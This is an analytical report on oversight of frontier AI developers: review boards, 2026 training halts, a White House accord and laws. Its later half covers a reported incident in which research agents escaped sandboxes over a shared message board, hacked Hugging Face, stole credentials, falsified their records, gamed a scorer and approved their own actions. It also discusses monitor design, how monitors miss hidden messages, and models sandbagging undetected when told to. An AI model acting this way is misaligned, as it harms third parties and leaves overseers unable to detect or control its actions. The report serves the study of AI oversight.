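Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Its eight outside members were to meet four times that year and advise the company on difficult questions about AI. Google employees petitioned to remove Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

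The council could only have given advice, so Google removed no check on its products by dissolving it. The episode showed how easily a company can dissolve a body it created, and that employees can have more influence than formal reviewers. Employee influence became important at OpenAI four years later.

### Releases that the joint safety board had not approved

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and used OpenAI's models in its products, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. In late 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first. After the article appeared, it confirmed that an early version of the model had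 contributed to the results and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

In her 2025 book *The Optimist*, the journalist Keach Hagey describes a second case from around the same time. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, asked for the paperwork and found that only one had been approved. According to Hagey, OpenAI's independent directors learned about the test in India only because an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway.

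The joint board seems to have had enough authority on paper, but Microsoft staff could start a test without its approval, so the technical means of stopping failed, as with the wholesaler's payment agent. The directors had a separate problem with information, because they relied on the chief executive to tell them what the joint board had done. The joint board could easily have fixed this by sending them a copy of every decision directly.

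### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to the nonprofit that then controlled the company, and most of its members held no shares. It had more authority and independence than any other review body at a frontier developer. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal, and nobody disputed their right to do so.

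Altman's removal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to any staff who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon at a price that depended on the company's survival. Altman returned, and Toner and two of the other directors who had voted against him left the board.

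In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes were working.

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected this account in *The Economist*. They wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming, and that ChatGPT was built on a model that had been available for months before the launch. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. It concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that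 Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot weigh the evidence behind it.

Both sides could be partly right, since a board may distrust the information it receives about safety without knowing of any unsafe product. For the design of review bodies, it matters more that OpenAI's directors, unlike bank supervisors, went straight to the most drastic measure. They had used almost none of the milder ones, such as ordering an outside audit or delaying a release, and they gave staff and investors almost no explanation. A legal right to refuse does little if the people who are overruled can take the staff and the money elsewhere within a week.

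### The Preparedness team

The Safety Advisory Group's work depends on the quality of the reports it reads, many of which the Preparedness team wrote. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI denied this, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the team still existed and that its leaders on biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all reported to the head of safety.

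OpenAI had assigned these subjects to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin argues that this left no single team with an overview of them all. Specialists may well test each subject better, but a model might be acceptable on each one separately and still be dangerous because of how its abilities combine, for example if it could both break into a laboratory's computers and redesign what it found there. Somebody has to check for such combinations, and the public statements do not show whether the head of safety or the Safety Advisory Group does this.

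OpenAI also lost experienced people. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists four recent departures, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of the company's AI safety teams.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work at least five times between July and October 2026. Most of these cases involved Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, or its successors. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI paused training in September after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

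| What stopped | How long | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, after the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | The public record names no body |
| Internal work on Astra, from 7 August | Until each project met stricter security rules | The public record names no body |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The public record names no body |
| Training of the most capable models, in September | Until 1 October | The public record names no body |
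| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, halted on 28 September | Still held back in November | Researchers raised concerns; the record does not show who decided |

These halts are good evidence that OpenAI can stop its own training and is willing to give something up to do so. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, says that projects would stay stopped until they met the new requirements. This rule is better than a fixed delay because a team cannot satisfy it by waiting. Toner, quoted by Axios, also called the August pause a positive sign and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards.

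The halts are much weaker evidence about review bodies. An outsider cannot distinguish a pause that Altman chose from one that the Safety and Security Committee forced on him. A committee shows its authority when it refuses something the leadership wants, and no public document describes such a refusal at OpenAI. Most of the halts also followed an incident. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case. CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company held the model back because of its own researchers' concerns, whereas Thiokol approved the Challenger launch despite its engineers' concerns.

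According to Axios, Anthropic took a different position in mid-August, arguing that its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each had reasons to look careful and to keep going. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was more cautious or had a more serious problem without independent access to the evidence.

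On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed moving review to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. The proposal would address one gap in the committee's powers, but only if somebody outside the training team could reject the document.

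### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they reveal.
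3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but as the National Law Review explains, it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

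The four layers could easily fail together. Suppose a developer's monitoring software does not look for agents that hide messages in ordinary network traffic. The internal team confirms that the software catches everything on its list. The auditor, hired by the company to test the software against the same list, agrees. The board committee reads two favourable reports. To find the gap, one of these reviewers would have to design its own tests, and the accord does not require that.

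It also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or limit the audit to subjects where it expects to do well. Two developers could then both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and an independent check on the auditors' work. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the text does leave the gap she describes.

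The National Law Review adds that companies need not publish the audit reports, and that the accord does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The accord requires the committee to see that the company fixes problems, but gives neither the committee nor the auditor explicit power to halt anything. On the five tests, the accord could improve information considerably and independence somewhat, but it adds almost nothing on authority or time.

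There is little public evidence of what the companies have done since. OpenAI already had a board committee when it signed, so it had little new to do under the fourth layer. In November it published the account of its safety process mentioned above. Kumari reported on 16 November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. Seven weeks is a short time to arrange an audit, but outsiders might not learn much more by waiting longer, since the reports may stay private.

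### Laws that require review

A few laws make such review compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. They must also assess the risk from models they use only internally and send the state a summary every three months. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. According to Help Net Security, researchers from Oxford and SaferAI could not find a named person or team responsible for these assessments in the companies' public documents.

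OpenAI has published a separate governance framework that matches its practices to the California law and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is useful to a regulator, but it also makes it easier for a company to treat compliance as having the right document, which is how decoupling often starts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

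Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, which makes the accord's third layer a legal duty rather than a promise. California's register of AI auditors addresses part of Desai's objection, because regulators and customers can look up who the auditors are. But registration does not make auditors independent of the companies that pay them.

When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature, the EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule will apply from December 2027, and governments may exempt police and border authorities where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

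As with the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, a second checker helps less when both checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches a day, and a trained checker wrongly confirms one in ten. One checker would let through ten, and two checkers whose mistakes were independent would let through one. But if half of each checker's mistakes involve people who look so alike that anybody would be fooled, the two together would still let through about five. The rule would work better if the second checker could not see the first one's answer or the system's confidence score.

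### Designing a board that the company cannot ignore

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. They do not recommend one design for every company, but some options protect a board much better than others.

An internal board gets information easily, but management can dismiss its members or close it. An external board is more independent but knows less about the company. Its members should be hard to remove, and how they vote should never be grounds for removal. Its funding should also be secure. Meta paid for its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, so the company could not cut the funding after an unwelcome ruling.

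If a company breaks a contract to follow the board's decisions, a court will typically order it to pay compensation rather than obey. Courts will usually enforce rights that come from a special class of shares or from the company's charter. For a release that cannot be undone, the legal basis of the board's power could therefore decide whether it has the authority to stop the release or only a claim for damages.

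Members of a board without legal power can still put pressure on a company by resigning. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans to put taser-armed drones in schools. Axon then paused the project. But members can resign only once, and the threat of resignation works only if the company cares about the publicity.

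### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until then, evaluators had mostly tested finished models through the kind of interface customers use. They could not see how a company's own agents behaved, what permissions those agents had or which incidents staff had classed as minor.

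GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such evaluators first examine how the company monitors its internal agents, how it limits what those agents can access, and whether its models are aligned. The evaluators would work continuously and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. They would also publish detailed reports at least every quarter, which would remedy one of the accord's main weaknesses.

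Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the plan a good but insufficient step, because the evaluators would have a bank supervisor's access but not her power to act, a series of increasingly severe measures or pay that does not come from the company they oversee. They propose that all participating developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A concern would go first to a named senior person in the company, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step.

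At the end of this process, the evaluators could stop a short list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents operate outside an isolated test environment. Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract between the developer and the outside body, and seek a law later. Relying on a contract at first is a serious weakness, because a developer might decide that paying damages costs less than delaying a training run. Shares with special voting rights, or outside control over some of the computing power, would make it harder for the developer to override a stop by paying damages.

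### Named owners and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner. The owner's name would be part of a longer record, which would also show who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. The record would cover releases and earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run. The supervisor would read all of it, while the public would see a summary without the objectors' names, so that junior employees could object safely.

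This would have answered the question that the halts of 2026 left open. But a company could give the job to someone with a title and no influence, who takes the blame when something goes wrong, so Rosenbacke and colleagues insist on a senior person.

Their last proposal is to publish two times for each new generation of models: how long the developer took to build it, and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and one team needs 150 days to review each of them. The first review ends 150 days after the first model is ready, and each later review falls another 30 days behind. The fifth review therefore ends 270 days after the fifth model is ready, by which time the company has finished two newer models.

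Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that no particular ratio between the two times is safe. A review's speed does not determine its quality, and a company can start measuring the first period late or define the review narrowly. They therefore want each developer to commit in advance to which checks it must finish before taking the next step, and the supervisor to keep the records. A company could publish the times, the rule and the names of the people with authority to order a stop without waiting for its competitors, since none of this reveals how its models work.

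The delay between a warning sign and an adequate response is also worth measuring. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised network traffic from the company's agents in May 2026, but the company understood what it meant only after an audit in July. During those two months, a committee with full authority to stop the agents would have had no reason to use it.

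## Incident reports and operating data on AI agents

OpenAI has published a timeline of the two months between the first sighting of its agents' unauthorised activity and the discovery of what it meant. Most of the timeline comes from two August 2026 documents, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI wrote both, so they are better evidence of the failures it admits than of how well its remedies work.

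### What staff saw and what they stopped

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The agents worked in isolated virtual computers, and many had no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. But they shared a service for installing software packages. On 12 May an agent that could not finish its task because a file was missing left a note on the service asking whether another agent had the file. Other agents found notes there and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had also used it to reach the internet.

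| Date | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Training went on |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to a test called ExploitGym and to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that somebody had taken control of the package service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; restarted the tests on 7 July |
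| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had been attacked | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Began to stop the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face; blocked the test completely |

The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack, which began two weeks later. The responders already knew that agents in the ExploitGym test were using a message board they were not supposed to have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the decision to let the test continue, which OpenAI has not explained in detail. One possible reason is that a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws can be expected to set off security alarms, so the alert may have looked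 like a sign that the test was working.

On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a break-in to software made by JFrog. They closed the hole, and OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. But the leaders in charge of detection and response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. Two other groups at OpenAI had already seen the board, but what they knew had not reached these leaders, much as the O-ring warnings had not reached senior managers at NASA.

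The restart on 7 July deserved as much review as a release. The repairs removed one way out of the test environment but did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for others. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet by another route, and by that evening they had a new message board. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common while it was training the model mainly responsible. To learn this before the restart, someone would have had to ask what the agents had been trying to do, as well as how they had got in.

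A committee that reviews only releases would not have asked about the model, because it was for internal research. Stix and colleagues want to close this gap.

### How long it took to find out and to stop

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents four days later, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that OpenAI's package service appeared in its investigation. OpenAI therefore needed an outsider's records to understand what its own agents had done, about eight weeks after a team first saw the message board.

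On 19 July, between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Responders began to stop the active tests that day and had blocked new ones by 20 July. On 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July the responders found one more saved version, which had seen little use, and shut it down.

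OpenAI says it is building tools that can find and halt tests across the company by type of task or agent. Its Control Room system can stop a model in 35 seconds, according to The Insider. That would remove most of the delay between deciding to stop a model and stopping it, but in May and June nobody had decided to stop one.

Notifying the people affected can add a further delay after an incident is discovered. In another 2026 case, an AI agent gained access in June to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The developer discovered this in August and notified the government in September. Better monitoring could have led to earlier discovery, but only a rule or a prompt decision by management could have shortened the delay between discovery and notification. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the victim on the day it made the connection and the public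 a day later.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. The team that noticed the message board in May could have used such a process to report what it had seen. The process helps only if the person who receives the report can recognise its importance and order a halt.

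### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

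OpenAI decided what the investigators would study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that they looked only at the week from 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope began on 26 June, but almost all the records they read came from that week. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The evidence about who knew what between May and July, which matters most for judging the company's procedures, therefore still comes mainly from OpenAI.

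The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. Bank examiners do not have this worry because banks cannot refuse to be examined.

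The investigators obtained more evidence by pointing out what was missing. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators' first two draft reports questioned the data and noted that it was incomplete, the company invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of records.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI mainly attributes the attack to attempts to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. Many already had the answer but believed an automated scorer would read their records to check whether they had obtained it properly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

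Because the agents believed somebody would check their methods, they worked on ways of falsifying their records instead of following the rules. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors see. Both may be right if they are describing different records. Either way, the attempts support Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule that a separate system should keep the log.

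The agents also developed a kind of approval procedure, with words for holding, vetoing and stopping an action. One agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Nobody with the right to give permission was involved. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But the agents that objected on the board, like those that objected by email in Shen and colleagues' experiments, were appealing to other agents, which could ignore them.

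### Seventy thousand messages

Reading all the agents' messages and files at one minute each would take one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. To keep up as the agents wrote them, OpenAI would have needed nine or ten people reading at all times, which means a staff of about 40. These figures exclude the much longer records of what each agent thought and did.

Wijk and colleagues had around 1,300 of these longer records and gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Even careful readers could misunderstand the material. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a project stage. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

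A small daily sample of the agents' messages would have been enough for OpenAI to notice the attack, but no one was taking one. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages concerned the attack, so five picked at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one about it. The volume of messages therefore does not fully explain why OpenAI failed to notice.

Sampling works much less well for rare events. If only one message in 10,000 had revealed the danger, someone who spent nearly 12 hours reading 700 of them would have had about a 7 per cent chance of finding one that did. To look for something that rare, an organisation has to use software to check every message.

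Another disadvantage of searching old records is that any harm has already happened. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work in 2026. At ten minutes each, one person would have needed about 13 years, so a search this large is practical only with automation. It can show a company how many incidents it has missed, but only monitoring during the work gives anyone a chance to interrupt.

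### Monitoring that calls a person

Before the incident, OpenAI was already using software to monitor agents that write code inside the company. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* summarises results that OpenAI published in March. About 1,000 conversations had needed human review, many of them from deliberate tests of the system, and none had reached the highest level of severity. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that this was a weak test, since employees report only what they notice.

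The monitoring did not cover the tests in which the attack began. OpenAI had also switched off its customer safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents with the most freedom to do damage therefore had less supervision than those writing ordinary code. The company says that its customer safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, and that the August version of its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face succeeded.

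OpenAI has since extended the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) divides it into four automated layers and a human response. Cheap checks come first and expensive ones later:

1. Small programs look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has set them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
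3. An investigating agent can read the whole history and run code in an isolated environment to work out what happened.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the record with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the system now covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting where the model can use tools. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a substantial safety overhead. A company under pressure to save computing power will have a reason to cut that overhead.

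A later layer here usually receives only the cases an earlier one has passed on, whereas in the layered review described earlier, each layer could stop what the others had let through. If three layers each recognise 90 per cent of the dangerous cases that reach them, independently of each other, only 73 per cent of dangerous cases reach a person. The first layer matters most because later layers cannot recover the cases it discards.

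OpenAI partly protects against this by sending the reviewer model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first layer did not flag. If the first layer never flags some new kind of misbehaviour, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the reviewer model receives at least one of the first 45 instances. This is a sensible way to find repeated misbehaviour, but it would probably miss something that an agent does only once.

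### The company's own results

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded events of July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

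These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also says it used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in July. A replay of the same events therefore shows that the company has fixed a known weakness, but not how often the monitors would miss unfamiliar behaviour.

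The breach in September is better evidence because OpenAI did not choose it. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been closed. OpenAI reports that its monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. In the earlier case, staff took about eight weeks after the first sighting to understand what was happening.

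One success is not enough to estimate a detection rate, because any breaches the monitors missed would not appear in the figures. The 18 minutes cover only the time until a person started reading, not the time she needed to understand the problem or halt the run. Planting new kinds of misbehaviour would give a better estimate of the miss rate, and OpenAI does test the system with simulated attacks and audits.

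Outsiders have reviewed OpenAI's AI monitoring system once. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose where the company had removed something, though they could in some earlier work.

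### The 30-minute rule

The monitors' most severe alerts now page people at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, just as the engineers at Morton Thiokol needed it to be on whoever wanted to launch Challenger. This also gives an on-call employee a defence if a researcher complains about a lost day of work.

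The rule might still have failed on 27 June. The responders that day had correctly traced the alert to agents in a hacking test that were exploring the network. If they had counted an explained alert as a false alarm, the test would have continued under the new rule too. OpenAI says it is writing clearer criteria for which behaviour staff must escalate, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The effectiveness of the 30-minute rule will depend on those criteria.

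The rule also depends on alerts being few enough. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and a monitor flags nine of those ten along with one in every thousand harmless actions. People would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and nine real ones. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 63 people working full time, and they would soon learn to expect false alarms.

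A second automated check that dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms would leave about ten, which one or two people could handle. But if it wrongly dismissed one in ten of the real alerts, only about eight of the ten dangerous actions would reach a reviewer. The company has to choose between overloading its reviewers and letting software discard some of the cases they most need to see. To choose sensibly, it has to measure both error rates.

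### People who approve an agent's requests

Ordinary users supervise agents more often than anyone else does. A programming agent typically asks its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of such requests.

As with the surveillance court, the approval rate alone does not show how carefully people read the requests. Other data from Anthropic suggest that some experienced users have stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch the agent and step in when needed. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. Stepping in works for a mistake in a file that the user can restore,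 but it is too late for a payment or a deleted database.

An engineer who spends five seconds on each of 200 agent requests a day will finish in about 17 minutes. If a proper check takes two minutes, the same requests will take six hours and 40 minutes, leaving her little time for her own work. An employer who expects real scrutiny therefore has to cap the number of requests per reviewer. When a reviewer reaches the cap, the agent should wait or another person should take over, because otherwise the cap will only make the reviewer hurry.

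The other solution is to ask the user less often. OpenAI's programming agent has a mode in which a second model examines actions that need special permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. A person is more likely to read three unusual requests a day than 200 mostly trivial ones, but must rely on the second model to pick the right three.

Planted errors are a more practical test for an engineer who reviews 200 requests a day than for a committee that decides about ten releases a year. If her employer adds four harmful requests a day, and the software blocks them whatever she answers, she will see 80 in 20 working days, enough for a reliable estimate of her miss rate. The employer should use the results to adjust her workload. If it uses them to punish her, she may start to refuse everything that looks unusual.

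### When the model recognises the test

Monitoring and committee review both rely on a model's behaviour under observation, and evidence is growing that capable models can tell when someone is testing them. The agents in July had read the published paper about their test and spent days reasoning about how the scorer worked. They were wrong about the scorer but had no doubt they were in a test.

A model's written reasoning has been some of the most useful evidence of what it is trying to do. After the incident, investigators could read the agents debating whether an action was allowed. This evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When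 OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection.

OpenAI found this mostly in tests where it had told the model to hide something, so the results do not show that Astra does so unprompted. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra respects security limits better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

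That last result is hard to interpret because monitorability also declined. The number of flags would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often and the monitors caught the same share of cases, or if Astra misbehaved just as often and the monitors' detection rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent. The drop may well reflect less misbehaviour, or a mix of the two, but a committee could not tell from the flags alone. It would need a measure that does not depend on the model's written reasoning, such as a comparison of its actions with network logs.

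A committee can learn much less from a good result when models recognise that they are being tested. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, and an evaluation detects it 90 per cent of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if dangerous models recognise the evaluation half the time and behave well when they do, the evaluation detects only 45 per cent of them, and the chance after a clean result is nearly 6 per cent, although the committee would see the same report.

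Repeating the evaluation or adding reviewers does not help much if the model recognises every version as a test. A committee can ask the testers how often the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether it behaves the same way in ordinary work, where it has less reason to think it is being tested. The committee can also approve a model for limited use first, with narrow permissions and logs the model cannot change, and review those logs before allowing wider use.
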